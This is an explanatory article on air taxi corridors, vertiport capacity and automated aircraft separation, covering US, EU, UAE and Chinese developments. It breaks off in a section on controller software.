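# Advanced air mobility corridors and the automated separation of aircraft

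## How aircraft are kept apart today and what air taxis would add

Advanced air mobility (AAM) is the transport of people and goods by new, mostly electric and increasingly automated aircraft on routes that aviation has served little or not at all. In cities it is called urban air mobility (UAM), and its best-known vehicle is the air taxi, which carries a few passengers between landing sites called vertiports. An air taxi is usually an eVTOL, an electric aircraft that takes off and lands vertically. Under most plans, these aircraft would fly in corridors, which are defined volumes of airspace around a route, open only to aircraft that meet certain performance and information-sharing rules.

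Planners expect corridors to carry more traffic than human controllers could direct by radio, so they propose that software keep the aircraft apart, a job known in aviation as separation assurance. Today people do nearly all of it, either pilots looking out of the window or controllers watching a screen and talking to pilots. Their methods are the starting point for any automated replacement.

### Visual and instrument flight rules

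Under visual flight rules (VFR), pilots look for other aircraft and steer clear of them, so the rules are mostly about whether the pilot can see. In much of the lower airspace of the United States, a pilot flying visually by day needs at least three statute miles (4.8 km) of visibility and must stay at least 500 feet below, 1,000 feet above and 2,000 feet to the side of any cloud. No rule sets a numerical minimum distance between two aircraft flying visually. Pilots may not fly so close that they create a collision hazard, and they judge for themselves how close that is.

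This defence is weak at high speed because of the limits of human eyesight. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation and runs its air traffic control, advises pilots to allow about 12.5 seconds between first seeing another aircraft and their own changing course. Pilots spend most of that time recognising the danger and deciding what to do. Two light aircraft flying head-on at 120 knots each get about 1.5 km closer in 12.5 seconds. At that distance, an 11-metre wingspan looks slightly smaller than the full Moon, and an aircraft on a collision course hardly moves across the windscreen, so it is hard to notice.

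Visual separation has also failed in places where operators want to fly air taxis. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter on a low-level route past Washington's Reagan National Airport collided with a regional jet on approach, killing all 67 people aboard both aircraft. The helicopter's crew had told the controller that they had the jet in sight and had accepted responsibility for avoiding it.

Instrument flight rules (IFR) allow flight in cloud, where pilots can't rely on seeing other aircraft. The pilot files a flight plan and follows a controller's clearance, and in controlled airspace the controller keeps instrument flights apart from one another. For these flights the rules set minimum distances, called separation minima. Typical radar minima are 3 nautical miles (5.6 km) near an airport and 5 nautical miles (9.3 km) between airports. The usual vertical minimum is 1,000 feet. The distances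 are large because they have to allow for radar error, the seconds between radar sweeps, and the time a controller and a pilot need to notice a problem, speak and react.

An aircraft pair needs only one of the two distances. Two airliners may cross directly above each other if 1,000 feet lie between them. A loss of separation therefore occurs only when both distances are too small at the same moment, which for traffic near an airport means

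horizontal distance < 3 nautical miles **and** vertical distance < 1,000 feet.

A conflict is a *predicted* loss of separation, meaning that on their present or planned paths, the two aircraft will satisfy both conditions at some time within the period being checked, called the look-ahead time. Suppose two aircraft at the same height are 13 nautical miles apart and flying towards each other, each at 120 knots. They close at 4 nautical miles a minute, so they will lose separation in two and a half minutes and, if nobody acts, collide 45 seconds later. A controller looking three minutes ahead has a conflict to resolve, while one looking only two minutes ahead does not have one yet. Any count of conflicts therefore depends on the look-ahead time and on how well the system predicts where the aircraft will go.

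The method depends partly on where the aircraft is. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets global aviation standards, sorts airspace into seven classes, A to G. In Class A, which begins at 18,000 feet in the United States, all flights are instrument flights and controllers separate them. Class B surrounds the busiest US airports and also admits visual flights. Controllers separate all aircraft there, but the minimum between a visual flight and a large or jet aircraft can be as low as 1.5 nautical miles or 500 feet vertically. Controllers do progressively less for visual flights in Classes C, D and E, and they separate no aircraft in Class G, which includes much of the air close to the ground. Few countries use Class F. An air taxi flying from a major airport to a suburb could pass through several of these classes in ten minutes, and responsibility for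 keeping it clear of a given helicopter could change during the flight.

### The three layers of conflict management

Pilots and controllers work within a layered system for keeping aircraft apart. ICAO's *Global Air Traffic Management Operational Concept* (Doc 9854, 2005) describes three layers of conflict management, each handling the conflicts that the previous layer did not resolve.

The outermost layer, strategic conflict management, stops conflicts from arising through route design, limits on how many flights may use an airport in an hour, and departure timing. By convention, for example, eastbound instrument flights cruise at odd thousands of feet and westbound ones at even thousands, which removes most head-on conflicts before take-off. This layer starts months ahead and continues until minutes before take-off, with some adjustment of arrival order in flight. Plans for air taxis rely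 heavily on one part of it, strategic deconfliction, in which a computer compares flight plans before departure and changes those that clash.

The next step is separation provision, which means keeping aircraft at least the minimum distance apart in flight. Somebody must detect a conflict, choose a solution, get the aircraft to carry it out and check that it has worked. Controllers usually do this some minutes before separation would be lost. The more common term in writing about air taxis is tactical deconfliction, which means resolving conflicts in flight by changing speed, route or altitude, usually between tens of seconds and a few minutes ahead.

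Collision avoidance is the last layer, used when separation provision has failed. Airliners carry a device that issues commands to climb or descend, typically 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach. A pilot flying visually who spots the other aircraft late has to turn hard to avoid it.

ICAO does not let designers count collision avoidance, the last layer, when they calculate whether separation provision is safe enough. An automated separator must therefore meet its own safety target, even if a collision-avoidance system would probably catch the conflicts it misses. The collision-avoidance system must be independent of the separator but compatible with it, so that the two do not issue contradictory orders.

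### How much traffic a controller can handle

A controller looks after a sector, a block of airspace that usually has its own radio frequency. Only one person can talk on the frequency at a time, and pilots repeat each instruction back so that the controller can catch a mishearing. Each exchange takes perhaps ten seconds, during which nobody else in the sector can receive an instruction. The controller also has to keep a mental picture of where every aircraft is going. Going from ten aircraft to twenty raises the number of pairs that might conflict from 45 to 190.

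The FAA long used a rule of thumb to decide when a sector between airports was getting too full. If an aircraft spends on average *T* minutes crossing the sector, the alert level for the number of aircraft present at once is

*N* = 5*T*/3,

up to a ceiling of 18. The formula amounts to allowing 36 seconds of the controller's time for each aircraft. A sector that takes six minutes to cross reaches its alert level at ten aircraft, and whatever the crossing time, one controller position handles at most about 100 aircraft an hour.

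Hiring more controllers to split up sectors adds limited capacity. If managers cut a sector that takes ten minutes to cross into two five-minute halves, each half can hold about half as many aircraft, so the total hardly changes, and every flight needs a handover in the middle. Cutting the sector along the direction of traffic adds capacity only while the streams stay separate, and over a city they converge on the same few vertiports. This rule relating capacity to crossing time probably also overestimates how many air taxis a controller can handle, because it came from aircraft in steady cruise. An air taxi takes off, climbs, descends and lands within minutes, and would need more instructions per minute of flight.

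The instrument separation minima also limit traffic. Aircraft flying at 120 knots and 3 nautical miles apart pass a given point every 90 seconds, or 40 an hour in a single lane at a single height. Visual flight would allow closer spacing, but it requires good weather and a pilot who can look out, and several manufacturers want to fly without a pilot.

Would-be operators had these limits in mind when they asked for something new. Uber Elevate, the ride-hailing company's former air taxi division, argued in its 2016 white paper that a first service could fly visually with existing air traffic control, but that a successful one would put so many aircraft over a city at once that new control systems would be necessary. NASA, the US space and aeronautics agency, takes a similar view. In *AI For Air Traffic Control and Advanced Air Mobility*, a slide presentation, Sultan (2025), the director of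 the agency's airspace programme, foresaw operations growing from tens of thousands to millions and warned that providing airspace and safety services in a human-centred way "limits scalability". Sultan did not date this growth or say what period the numbers cover. The FAA handles about tens of thousands of flights in a day, but the millions are an expectation about an industry that has not yet sold any seats.

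The first real air taxi network is in Dubai, where the vertiport developer Skyports Infrastructure has built a site at Dubai Marina that can take up to 21,000 landings a year, or 58 a day, according to *Dubai certifies second vertiport for Joby air taxi service* (Browning, 2026). The company plans four sites in the city. If all four were that busy, the network would see about 230 landings a day, or about 14 an hour over a sixteen-hour day. By the FAA's rule of thumb, a single controller could handle that number, but the controllers around Dubai International Airport are already busy and would have to fit the air taxis in among the airliners.

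So the case for automated separation rests on the services that companies hope to build later, rather than those they are about to launch. Sultan accordingly divided the change into three phases. In the initial phase, a pilot is on board and current regulations apply, with new routes where necessary and local agreements to fill the gaps. The middle phase introduces remote pilots, cooperative areas of airspace and new safety-critical automation. Only the mature phase has an extensive new regulatory framework, with people supervising automation that performs most of the tasks. NASA's research starts with the outermost ICAO layer, strategic deconfliction, and adds tactical deconfliction later, before turning to how to keep operations going when something breaks.

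### Air taxis in December 2026

No eVTOL has yet received an FAA type certificate, which confirms that a design meets the regulator's safety standards, and nobody bought an air taxi ticket in 2026, according to *The year in eVTOLs* (1 December 2026), a review by the aviation trade journal AIN. Uber Elevate expected to start service in 2023. Joby Aviation, the Californian manufacturer that acquired it, aimed for 2024, and the industry has also missed its later targets of 2025 and 2026.

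Under the FAA's eVTOL Integration Pilot Program, state and local governments work with manufacturers and operators to fly useful missions before the aircraft have type certificates. In the first mission, in July 2026, two Beta Technologies aircraft relayed a genetically modified pig heart from Blacksburg, Virginia, to Baltimore. Both were electric aeroplanes that use a runway rather than eVTOLs. AIN reported that electric and hybrid aircraft have since flown routes in about a dozen states, with cargo including medicines and disaster-response equipment. According to *eIPP Flight Operations Begin* (Ryan, 2026), the programme's eight projects should run for at least three years, and the FAA intends to use their data when it writes rules for the new aircraft.

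Some of these flights were highly automated. In Louisiana, the helicopter operator Bristow flew an uncrewed hybrid-electric cargo aircraft made by Elroy Air. Joby sent an autonomous Cessna Caravan across the country with a safety pilot aboard who, the company said, made no control inputs on the eastbound leg. Such flights test whether an aircraft can fly itself, but they give little evidence about whether automation can keep twenty aircraft apart over a city.

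Joby and its rival Archer Aviation both said in their autumn results that they now expect to begin passenger flights in the United States in 2027 (Ryan, 2026, *Joby, Archer Push Initial Passenger Operations to 2027*). Joby still has to train FAA pilots and do more flight tests of its own before those pilots start evaluating the aircraft for certification. Archer had permission for piloted demonstration flights in Los Angeles, but only from a runway, and as of early November it had not yet made a piloted transition from vertical to wing-borne flight.

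Dubai may be the first to launch an air taxi service. *Dubai targets first half of 2027 for commercial air taxi launch* (Christou, 2026) reports that the city's Roads and Transport Authority hopes to open a service in that period, with two aircraft flying between Dubai Marina and the international airport. The United Arab Emirates' aviation regulator has certified both vertiports but has not yet approved Joby's aircraft. The transport authority has said that flights could begin before US certification is complete, with the local process drawing on FAA-validated data.

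China has gone furthest in certifying air taxis. EHang's EH216-S, a small passenger eVTOL with sixteen rotors and no pilot, holds type, production and airworthiness certificates. *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL* (闫, 2026) reports that in 2025 the Chinese regulator gave an operating certificate to Hey Airlines, EHang's joint venture in Hefei. EHang had announced public ticket sales for March 2026, but they had not begun by mid-July. The company told 凤凰网安徽 (*亿航智能裁员风波背后*, 2026) that it was working through additional operating and safety requirements from the regulator.

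Then a piloted light sport aircraft had a serious accident in late June. EHang was not directly involved, but its founder, Hu Huazhi, told investors in August that the authorities' general caution had delayed the final approval for Hefei (吴, *商业化审批延后，亿航智能撤回全年营收指引*, 2026). Hu had reason to blame the regulator for a bad quarter, but the business magazine Caixin gave the same account of the wider industry in *监管收紧致载人业务前景不明 亿航撤回6亿元年营收指引* (2026), reporting that approvals, deliveries and commercial launches had all slowed since the end of June. Aviation Week's *EHang Exports Sandbox Model To Vietnam Amid China Delay* describes the delay as indefinite.

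Hey Airlines flies invited guests and journalists on a fixed sightseeing loop that starts and ends at the same pad in a Hefei park. In 大皖新闻's *活力中国调研行|科幻成真！合肥骆岗公园“空中飞的”开展商业化试运行* (2026), Jiang Chuanjin, the airline's head of government and legal affairs, gave a sensible reason for going slowly. He said an airworthiness certificate proves that the aircraft meets its design specification, but safe operation also depends on people, surroundings and management, which the airline can only test by operating.

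### What software would have to prove

Jiang's distinction applies with more force to separation, because separation is not a property of any one aircraft. According to the FAA's *Advanced Air Mobility* page, the agency has finished updating its regulations so that powered-lift aircraft, the legal category that covers most winged air taxis, can operate in US airspace. Those changes let air taxis join the existing system, in which a pilot looks out for other aircraft or a controller gives instructions, but they do not settle the conditions under which a computer could take over either role. There is no international answer yet either. In Bangkok on 1 December 2026, ICAO presented a joint statement calling for harmonised standards and the safe integration of new aircraft into existing airspace, but ICAO's secretary general, Juan Carlos Salazar, said the text is not legally binding (Xinhua,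 *Bangkok air mobility forum closes with global statement on air taxis, drones*, 2026).

Before software takes over separation provision, someone has to show that it detects conflicts in time, that its solutions do not create new conflicts with third aircraft, and that the aircraft can fly the manoeuvres it orders. It must do this often enough to meet a numerical safety target without relying on the collision-avoidance layer behind it. The demonstration has to cover normal operations and also abnormal situations such as a lost data link, a wrong position report, or a closed vertiport with six aircraft inbound on limited batteries. A controller would improvise in such situations, but software follows its design, so the designers need to know beforehand how it will respond.

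Counting safe flights will not provide the proof at this stage. 吴 said EHang's EH216 series had made nearly 100,000 safe flights. If that means 100,000 flights without an accident, and each flight carried the same independent risk, the true accident rate could still be as high as about 3 in 100,000 flights (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, roughly 3 divided by the number of flights). Airlines have about one fatal accident in several million flights. Even ten million sightseeing loops with little other traffic nearby would provide almost no evidence about separation.

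Engineers can check conventional software by writing down what the program must do, tracing each requirement to the code that carries it out, and testing or mathematically proving that the code complies. Some researchers now propose using a learned policy instead of such software. A learned policy is a function, usually a neural network, that takes in the observed traffic and outputs a manoeuvre. A computer produces it by trial and error in simulation, scoring the outcome of each attempt and adjusting a large set of numbers until the scores improve. Such a policy is attractive because it may find good solutions in dense traffic for which nobody knows how to write rules.

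No line of code in a learned policy corresponds to "keep 3 miles apart". Safety affects its behavior only through the score it is trained to maximize, and a policy can score very well on average while mishandling an arrangement of aircraft that seldom came up in training. It has also learned from simulated pilots, winds and radio links, which may differ from real ones in ways that matter. Sultan listed merging and spacing, along with detect and avoid, among the uses of machine learning that NASA was considering, and listed verification, assurance and a means of compliance for certification as capabilities those uses would require. The assurance question is whether anyone can establish, before the dense traffic exists, how often a learned policy will let two aircraft come too close.

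## Laying out a corridor, its vertiports and its services

The more conflicts that routes and schedules prevent, the less often a controller, a written rule or a learned policy has to act to separate aircraft. The main US plan for such routes is the FAA's *Urban Air Mobility Concept of Operations* 2.0, dated April 2023. It is a non-binding concept that leaves most of the numbers to later work. The FAA promised further editions, but version 2.0 still appears to be the latest.

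### What a corridor is

Inside an FAA corridor, operators rather than controllers keep aircraft separated, using shared flight plans, agreed rules and equipment on board. Entry depends on performance rather than aircraft type, so a helicopter would qualify on the same terms as an air taxi, by navigating accurately enough and sharing its flight plans.

Aircraft join and leave a corridor at defined entry and exit points. Outside the corridor, the ordinary rules of the airspace class apply, so an air taxi that leaves a corridor inside Class B airspace comes back under a controller's direction. Controllers also keep the other aircraft they direct out of an open corridor, and the FAA decides when a corridor is open. Where pilots fly visually without a controller, safety depends on outside pilots respecting the charted boundary and on the aircraft inside detecting intruders.

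In the National Business Aviation Association's *FAA Unveils Initial Airspace Concept for AAM Operations* (2020), the association's Heidi Williams compared corridors to the existing charted routes that pilots flying visually use to cross the busy airspace over Los Angeles and Phoenix. But those pilots keep apart by sight, so the routes depend on good weather.

The simplest corridor is a single one-way track. It has no oncoming traffic, so the remaining conflicts come from merging and from fast aircraft catching slow ones. If a 150-knot aircraft follows a 120-knot aircraft along a track 20 nautical miles long, it has to enter 6.4 nautical miles behind, or else slow down, to still be 3 nautical miles behind when the leader reaches the far end. The FAA's next step is therefore a passing zone, where the corridor becomes wider or deeper so that one aircraft can overtake beside or above another.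 The step after that is several parallel tracks. In its announcement of version 2.0, the FAA (2023) described this as growth from single one-way paths to routes serving multiple flows. Each addition creates new kinds of conflict, since an overtaking aircraft has to rejoin its track and neighbouring tracks may carry opposing traffic. The spacing needed between tracks depends on navigation accuracy and the safety target.

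The FAA's *Urban Air Mobility Overview* (2022), a slide presentation, summarises an attempt to fit corridors around existing traffic. The routes were about as long as intended, but they bent, and many had to run lower than planned or change height along the way. The height of the corridor mattered more than its width. Near airports, the space available depended on which runways were in use, so a corridor that is clear in a west wind may lie under the approach path in an east wind. The corridors also affected an average of 15 private-aircraft or helicopter operations, though the slides don't state the period. The analysts concluded that there was "No Green Space", meaning no unused airspace that planners could simply assign to air taxis.

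### Three stages

The FAA's three stages broadly match the phases Sultan described for NASA. In the initial stage, piloted air taxis use existing helicopter routes and landing sites and talk to controllers where the airspace requires it, so they don't need corridors.

Corridors are introduced at the midterm stage, when there is too much traffic for that arrangement. Operators share their plans, follow common practices and take over from controllers in separating aircraft inside the corridor. This shift may require new regulations. Pilots also get more help from automation. In the mature stage, the FAA envisions networks of routes or larger cooperative areas, with highly automated traffic management and aircraft that fly under remote supervision or by themselves.

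The FAA gives no dates for these stages. The U.S. government's *Advanced Air Mobility National Strategy* (2025) sets a goal of demonstrations and initial operations by 2027, using existing airports. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025), the strategy anticipates operations in multiple urban and rural areas by 2030 and fully autonomous flight by 2035.

The initial stage may last longer than the traffic forecasts imply. The Air Current reported that, in simulations by NASA and Joby, some busy Class B airports could handle 40 to 55 air taxi operations an hour after fairly simple changes to procedures, without overloading controllers. Joby has an interest in showing that it can start without new infrastructure, but the simulations used a realistic control-tower simulator. If the result carries over to real towers, a city could run a sizeable first network before it had to build the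 corridor system.

### Who shares what with whom

Once controllers stop separating the traffic, operators need another way to know about each other's flights. Each flight has an operational intent, a statement of where it will go and when. The operator sends it to a provider of services for UAM (PSU), which may be an outside company or the operator itself. The PSU checks the intent against other flights and closed airspace. Several PSUs can serve one city, so they form a network and use a discovery service to find which others have flights in the same area. The FAA approves the providers and can close a corridor at any time, but it does not run the exchange of flight information.

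Cooperative operating practices govern that exchange. The industry writes them, and the FAA approves those that affect safety, fairness or the balance of demand and capacity. NASA's *NExCT Cooperative Operating Practices Framework Memorandum* (2024) lists sixteen topics that such practices should cover, from bad weather to penalties for breaking the agreement. In its sample rule, a small drone with nobody aboard gives way to an air taxi by passing below, behind or to the left of it, unless the drone is on an emergency mission.

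*National Campaign (NC)-1 Strategic Conflict Management Simulation (X4) Community Based Rules* (Isaacson, Cheng and Witzberger, 2022) describes the most detailed trial of the process so far, in which NASA and seven companies agreed on 24 rules for simulated traffic around Dallas–Fort Worth. They argued longest over how to tell whether a flight is keeping to its plan. Some participants wanted continuous checks along the whole path, while others thought checks at a few scheduling points would do. They agreed on the principle only after moving the numbers out of the rule and into notes that applied to the simulation alone, so the limits that matter for safety were still undecided.

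All eight participants, including NASA, passed the tests of their own software. When they connected their systems, only five completed all of the first joint simulation, and only four completed all of the second. Isaacson and colleagues also observed that one to three participants usually dominated the discussion of a topic. This may be efficient for drafting a technical standard, but it is more of a concern when the rules govern airspace that competitors and outsiders have to share.

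One set of these rules covers demand-capacity balancing. A PSU counts the flights planned for a vertiport or a stretch of corridor in a given period, compares the count with the stated capacity, and delays the excess flights. This does not by itself keep aircraft apart. Two arrivals ten seconds apart satisfy a limit of two in twelve minutes, so strategic deconfliction has to separate them.

### One flight from request to landing

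Suppose an operator following the rules from the Dallas simulation wants to fly 16 nautical miles between two vertiports, leaving at 7:58. The cruise takes eight minutes at 120 knots, and the climb and landing take two minutes each, so the flight arrives at 8:10.

The operator's PSU receives a plan with a departure time, timed waypoints and an arrival time. It checks that the route follows a track in the permitted direction, respects the speed limits and avoids closed airspace. Then it looks up the capacity of both vertiports, which in the simulation was two movements per twelve minutes, and finds that the destination already has movements at 8:02 and 8:05. The simulation gave priority to flights in the order they were requested, so the new flight has to give way. The PSU finds room at 8:18 and the operator accepts a departure at 8:06, which means the passengers wait eight minutes on the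 ground, where the delay uses no battery. The PSU then shares the confirmed intent with the network.

In flight, the aircraft reports its position at least every five seconds. If it is more than 1,500 feet to the side of a planned point, more than 250 feet above or below it, or more than 60 seconds early or late, the PSU marks it as non-conforming, and the other providers can see this. The PSU does the same if it receives no position report for ten seconds. The team based that limit on signal dropouts of about the same length in earlier flight demonstrations, not on an analysis of how long a gap is safe. The aircraft leaves the corridor at its exit point, lands, and moves off the pad.

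These tolerances are tight enough for scheduling but not for keeping aircraft apart. At 120 knots, an aircraft flies 2 nautical miles in 60 seconds. Two aircraft might be due to pass a point 90 seconds apart, which is 3 nautical miles. If the first is a minute late and the second a minute early, both still conform to their plans, but the second reaches the point 30 seconds before the first. Even a well-planned corridor therefore needs tactical deconfliction to detect such conflicts in flight.

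### How much traffic fits

The hourly flow along a track is speed divided by spacing:

*F* = *v*/*d*.

At 120 knots, reducing the spacing between aircraft from the 3-nautical-mile radar minimum to half a nautical mile raises the flow from 40 aircraft an hour to 240, or one every 15 seconds. If the track leads to a landing site that can handle three movements (landings or take-offs) every 15 minutes, the site can take 12 movements an hour, of which six are arrivals. A rooftop with one pad and no parking would handle about that many if each aircraft occupied the pad for ten minutes between touching down and clearing the site.

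The landing site therefore limits the number of arrivals. A track that could deliver 40 aircraft an hour at 3-mile spacing delivers only six, and reducing the spacing to half a mile would not raise that number. The 3-mile spacing would become the limit only if the track served seven such sites. A single track at that spacing could deliver the Dubai Marina vertiport's full daily capacity of 58 landings in an hour and a half.

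Larger vertiports change the answer. Guerreiro, Hagen and colleagues (2020), in *Capacity and Throughput of Urban Air Mobility Vertiports*, modelled a site with *N*ₚ pads and *N*ₛ parking spaces. If a landing occupies a pad for time *t*ₐ, a take-off occupies it for *t*_d, and an aircraft spends *t*ₛ on the ground in between, the number of movements possible in a period *T* is

*C* = the smaller of 2*N*ₛ*T*/*t*ₛ and 2*N*ₚ*T*/(*t*ₐ + *t*_d).

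The first expression is the limit from parking, and the second is the limit from pads. Both contain a factor of two because every visit involves a landing and a take-off. With six pads and one minute per movement, the pads allow 90 movements in 15 minutes. With 38 parking spaces and an average stay of 15 minutes, parking allows only 76 movements.

Actual schedules handle fewer movements than the formula gives. With a long queue of aircraft whose stays varied at random around 15 minutes, that vertiport averaged about 64 movements per 15 minutes. The scheduler served requests in order, which left gaps on the pads, including one of 57 seconds that was too short for a 60-second movement. In a simulated day across 102 vertiports around Dallas, stays at the same vertiport were shorter, so the pads limited its capacity. Its traffic peaked at 70 movements per 15 minutes, compared with a theoretical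 90.

| | Movements an hour | Arrivals an hour |
|---|---:|---:|
| One-way track, 120 knots, 3-nautical-mile spacing | 40 | 40 |
| One-way track, 120 knots, half-mile spacing | 240 | 240 |
| Site limited to three movements per 15 minutes | 12 | 6 |
| Vertiport limit used by Isaacson and colleagues | 10 | 5 |
| Busiest Dallas vertiport, formula (Guerreiro and colleagues) | 360 | 180 |
| Busiest Dallas vertiport, simulated peak | 280 | 140 |

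At 140 arrivals an hour, the corridor is what limits traffic. The vertiport would need four inbound tracks at 3-mile spacing, or one track with aircraft about 0.86 nautical miles apart. The case for an automated separator that can handle close spacing therefore depends on someone building vertiports this large, or on many small ones sharing a track.

The Dallas numbers are optimistic because Guerreiro and colleagues allowed no time for charging, let all six pads work independently and switched off every airspace constraint. If charging raised the average stay to 30 minutes, the formula would give 152 movements an hour instead of 360. The simulated fleet also made 51,632 flights to serve 25,472 trips, because aircraft had to fly to where the next passengers were or make room for others. About half of the traffic in the corridors would therefore carry no passengers.

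Studies that start from available sites give less optimistic results. Das Biswas, Gerardus and colleagues, in *Initial Estimation of the Number of Urban Air Mobility Operations at Aerodromes*, estimated how many pads and gates would fit at nine places in the Chicago area. The limits on pads and gates alone cut the number of flights by 63% or 69%, depending on the assumed interval between arrivals. Earlier work by the same Purdue University programme found that pads and gates would block 81% to 93% of candidate trips in San Francisco, but it probably overstated the problem because its method did not let aircraft queue. The Dallas vertiports did better largely because the modellers had sized each one to its expected demand, which is harder to do in a city where roofs are expensive.

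Better scheduling recovers some of the loss. An optimised schedule reduced delay by up to half in *Vertiport Terminal Scheduling and Throughput Analysis for Multiple Surface Directions* (2024), a case study of a planned vertiport at Seoul's Gimpo airport. *Demand and Capacity Modeling for Advanced Air Mobility* (2024) found a weaker link between parking spaces and delay than earlier studies had, so extra parking may help less than planners hope. Pad size is also unsettled. Comoglio (2026), in *FAA Draft Vertiport Design Standards Remove Weight and Size Limits*, reported that the agency's October draft moves to performance-based standards.

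Any capacity figure also depends on how much delay is tolerable. For airports, the FAA has defined practical capacity as the traffic at which the average delay reaches four minutes, according to *Comparing the Capacity of Different Vertiport Topologies Using Discrete Event Simulation* (2024). A four-minute delay matters little to an airliner, but it is a third of the twelve-minute flight above, and an aircraft may not have enough battery to hover that long.

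### Disputes over the design

The sharpest disagreement is over aircraft that are only crossing a corridor. In version 1.0 of its concept, published in 2020, the FAA required every crossing aircraft to obtain a confirmed operational intent from a PSU, so a private pilot or a police helicopter would have had to join the air taxi system to cross. By 2022 the FAA had called this restrictive and was considering requirements that varied with the class of airspace.

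| Airspace class | Corridor needed? | Examples of what a crossing aircraft must do |
|---|---|---|
| B | Yes | Obtain a confirmed operational intent |
| C | Yes | Broadcast its position; cross at set points, level, at constant speed and without turning |
| D | Where required | Much the same as in Class C |
| E | In poor visibility; eventually in good weather too | Broadcast its position |

Air taxis must take on more duties where crossing pilots have fewer. In Class B, the FAA expected basic tactical equipment to be enough inside a corridor, because every crossing would be in the plan. In the other classes, it expected air taxis to have more capable equipment. An automated separation system for a Class E corridor therefore has to handle aircraft with known positions but unknown intentions.

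Equal access is also a problem between operators. A first-requested, first-served rule favours a large company that can publish a timetable months ahead over a small one that sells rides on demand. It also rewards anyone who books good slots speculatively and cancels later. Isaacson and colleagues anticipated such gaming and included a rule that PSUs keep records for auditors. NASA left open whether aircraft outside the scheme could see the shared plans, even to keep themselves clear. US law gives citizens a public right of transit through navigable airspace, so the FAA will have to show that a corridor leaves other users a reasonable way through. Williams of the NBAA supported corridors but warned against undoing gains that existing users had made.

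Corridors concentrate noise as well as traffic. In 2014 the FAA moved departures from Phoenix onto narrow satellite-guided routes, and neighbourhoods that had heard few jets began to hear many. The city and residents sued, and in 2017 a federal appeals court struck down the routes. Air taxis are much quieter than jets, but they fly lower, and halving the height of an aircraft overhead makes it about 6 decibels louder on the ground. The low, bent corridors in the FAA's analysis are therefore also bad for noise. NASA expects local communities to contribute noise and privacy practices to the operators' agreements. A US city has little power over airspace, so it has more influence when deciding whether to permit a vertiport.

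Some critics doubt that corridors are the right structure. Aerospace America found that reactions to version 2.0 ranged from approval to doubts about whether corridors were feasible. The alternative is to let each aircraft fly fairly directly to its destination under common rules, perhaps in a new airspace category such as the proposed "Class X". Simulations from the European Metropolis project, which reported in 2015, support allowing some freedom. Researchers led by Delft University of Technology compared four designs for extremely dense city traffic. The best overall assigned heights by direction of travel but left the horizontal route free, and it performed better than fixed tubes.

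*Decentralized Coordination of Autonomous Traffic Through Advanced Air Mobility Corridors* (Aloor and Balakrishnan, 2026) offers a partial defence of corridors. Its simulated aircraft learned to pass through corridors 600 metres wide without a central coordinator, and stayed inside the boundaries more than 94% of the time. Breaches of the 300-metre minimum separation required intervention less than 8% of the time in light and medium traffic, and about 17% of the time in the heaviest traffic with a fork in the route. All the test layouts were corridors, so the experiment does not measure what straighter routes would save. The main attraction of a corridor is that every other pilot can see on a chart where the air taxis will be, so efficiency alone does not settle whether to use one. That visibility is probably worth a longer route for the first networks, which have few aircraft of their own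 and a lot of other traffic nearby.

### Europe and the United Arab Emirates

The European Union has put more of its scheme into law. Its U-space regulations, in force since January 2023, let member states designate airspace where drones may fly only with support from certified service providers. Four services are compulsory: remote identification, information about airspace limits, flight authorisation and traffic information. The authorisation service checks whether each planned flight overlaps with others in space and time. Like the Dallas rules, it handles requests of equal priority in the order they arrive, though in the EU legislators rather than operators wrote that rule.

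U-space is designed for uncrewed aircraft, so different rules apply to a piloted air taxi that enters it. In controlled airspace, controllers can reshape the U-space area to keep crewed and uncrewed traffic apart. Elsewhere, a crewed aircraft must continuously send its position to the service providers, and European guidance allows it to use inexpensive transmitters or even mobile-phone networks. This requirement is similar to the FAA's idea for Class E airspace and much less demanding than requiring a confirmed intent. It also means that the drone or its operator has to respond if a pilot turns without warning.

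In February 2025 the United Arab Emirates' civil aviation authority announced that it would map corridors for piloted and autonomous air taxis and cargo drones, linking the main airports with well-known city locations, and would define the routes and rules within 20 months. Dubai's first planned service needs only one link, from the Marina to the international airport. The four sites planned for the city make six possible pairs, few enough for each pair to have its own route where the airspace allows. The 102 vertiports in the Dallas simulation make 5,151 pairs. In a network of that size, routes have to share tracks, and aircraft must be kept apart mostly where those tracks merge.

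## Deciding who or what keeps the aircraft apart

Where two tracks merge above a vertiport, one aircraft must go first, and a person or system must make sure the other waits. ICAO calls whoever or whatever does this the separator, and its operational concept requires everyone to know who or what that is before separation begins. The separator is the airspace user (the pilot or operator) by default, unless safety or the design of the system calls for a separation service.

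Airliners have long relied on air traffic controllers to keep them apart. When instrument flight began, only a central controller could collect everyone's flight plans and, later, see everyone on radar. Operators can now share that information directly, so there is again a choice to make for air taxis. The options are controllers with better software, pilots using their eyes, a central computer on the ground, and automation that each operator runs for itself.

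### Controllers with better software

Controllers already keep aircraft apart, using written separation minima and after long training, and responsibility for mistakes is clear. They can also plan further ahead than most automation in use today. A controller who has cleared an aircraft to turn knows where the turn will end. Detect-and-avoid (DAA) equipment, which senses other traffic for an uncrewed aircraft as a pilot's eyes would, uses only the other aircraft's current position and motion, so it usually predicts tens of seconds ahead.

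The main objection is the limit on voice control, which gets worse when the pilot is not on board. *The Viability of Digital Flight, Part 1* (Lacher, Wing and colleagues, 2025) summarises the findings of a NASA-sponsored working group that looked at remote pilots who each handle several aircraft. Such a pilot might have to talk to several controllers on different frequencies at once and could mix up the aircraft or the controllers. Slow replies would lead controllers to leave larger gaps between aircraft, reducing capacity.

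Software could relieve controllers of some work, and the FAA is spending heavily on it, but the agency's new traffic-planning system does not separate aircraft. In June 2026 the FAA hired the company Air Space Intelligence to supply two linked products, according to the agency's *Duffy Selects Air Space Intelligence* (2026). The first compares air traffic demand with capacity, and the second, SMART, uses that data to recommend routes and schedules. BigGo Finance's *FAA Takes $875 Million AI Route Tool to All 22 Centers* (2026) reports that SMART combines 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing. FAA specialists in Washington check its recommendations before they go to control facilities, where controllers can accept or refuse them.

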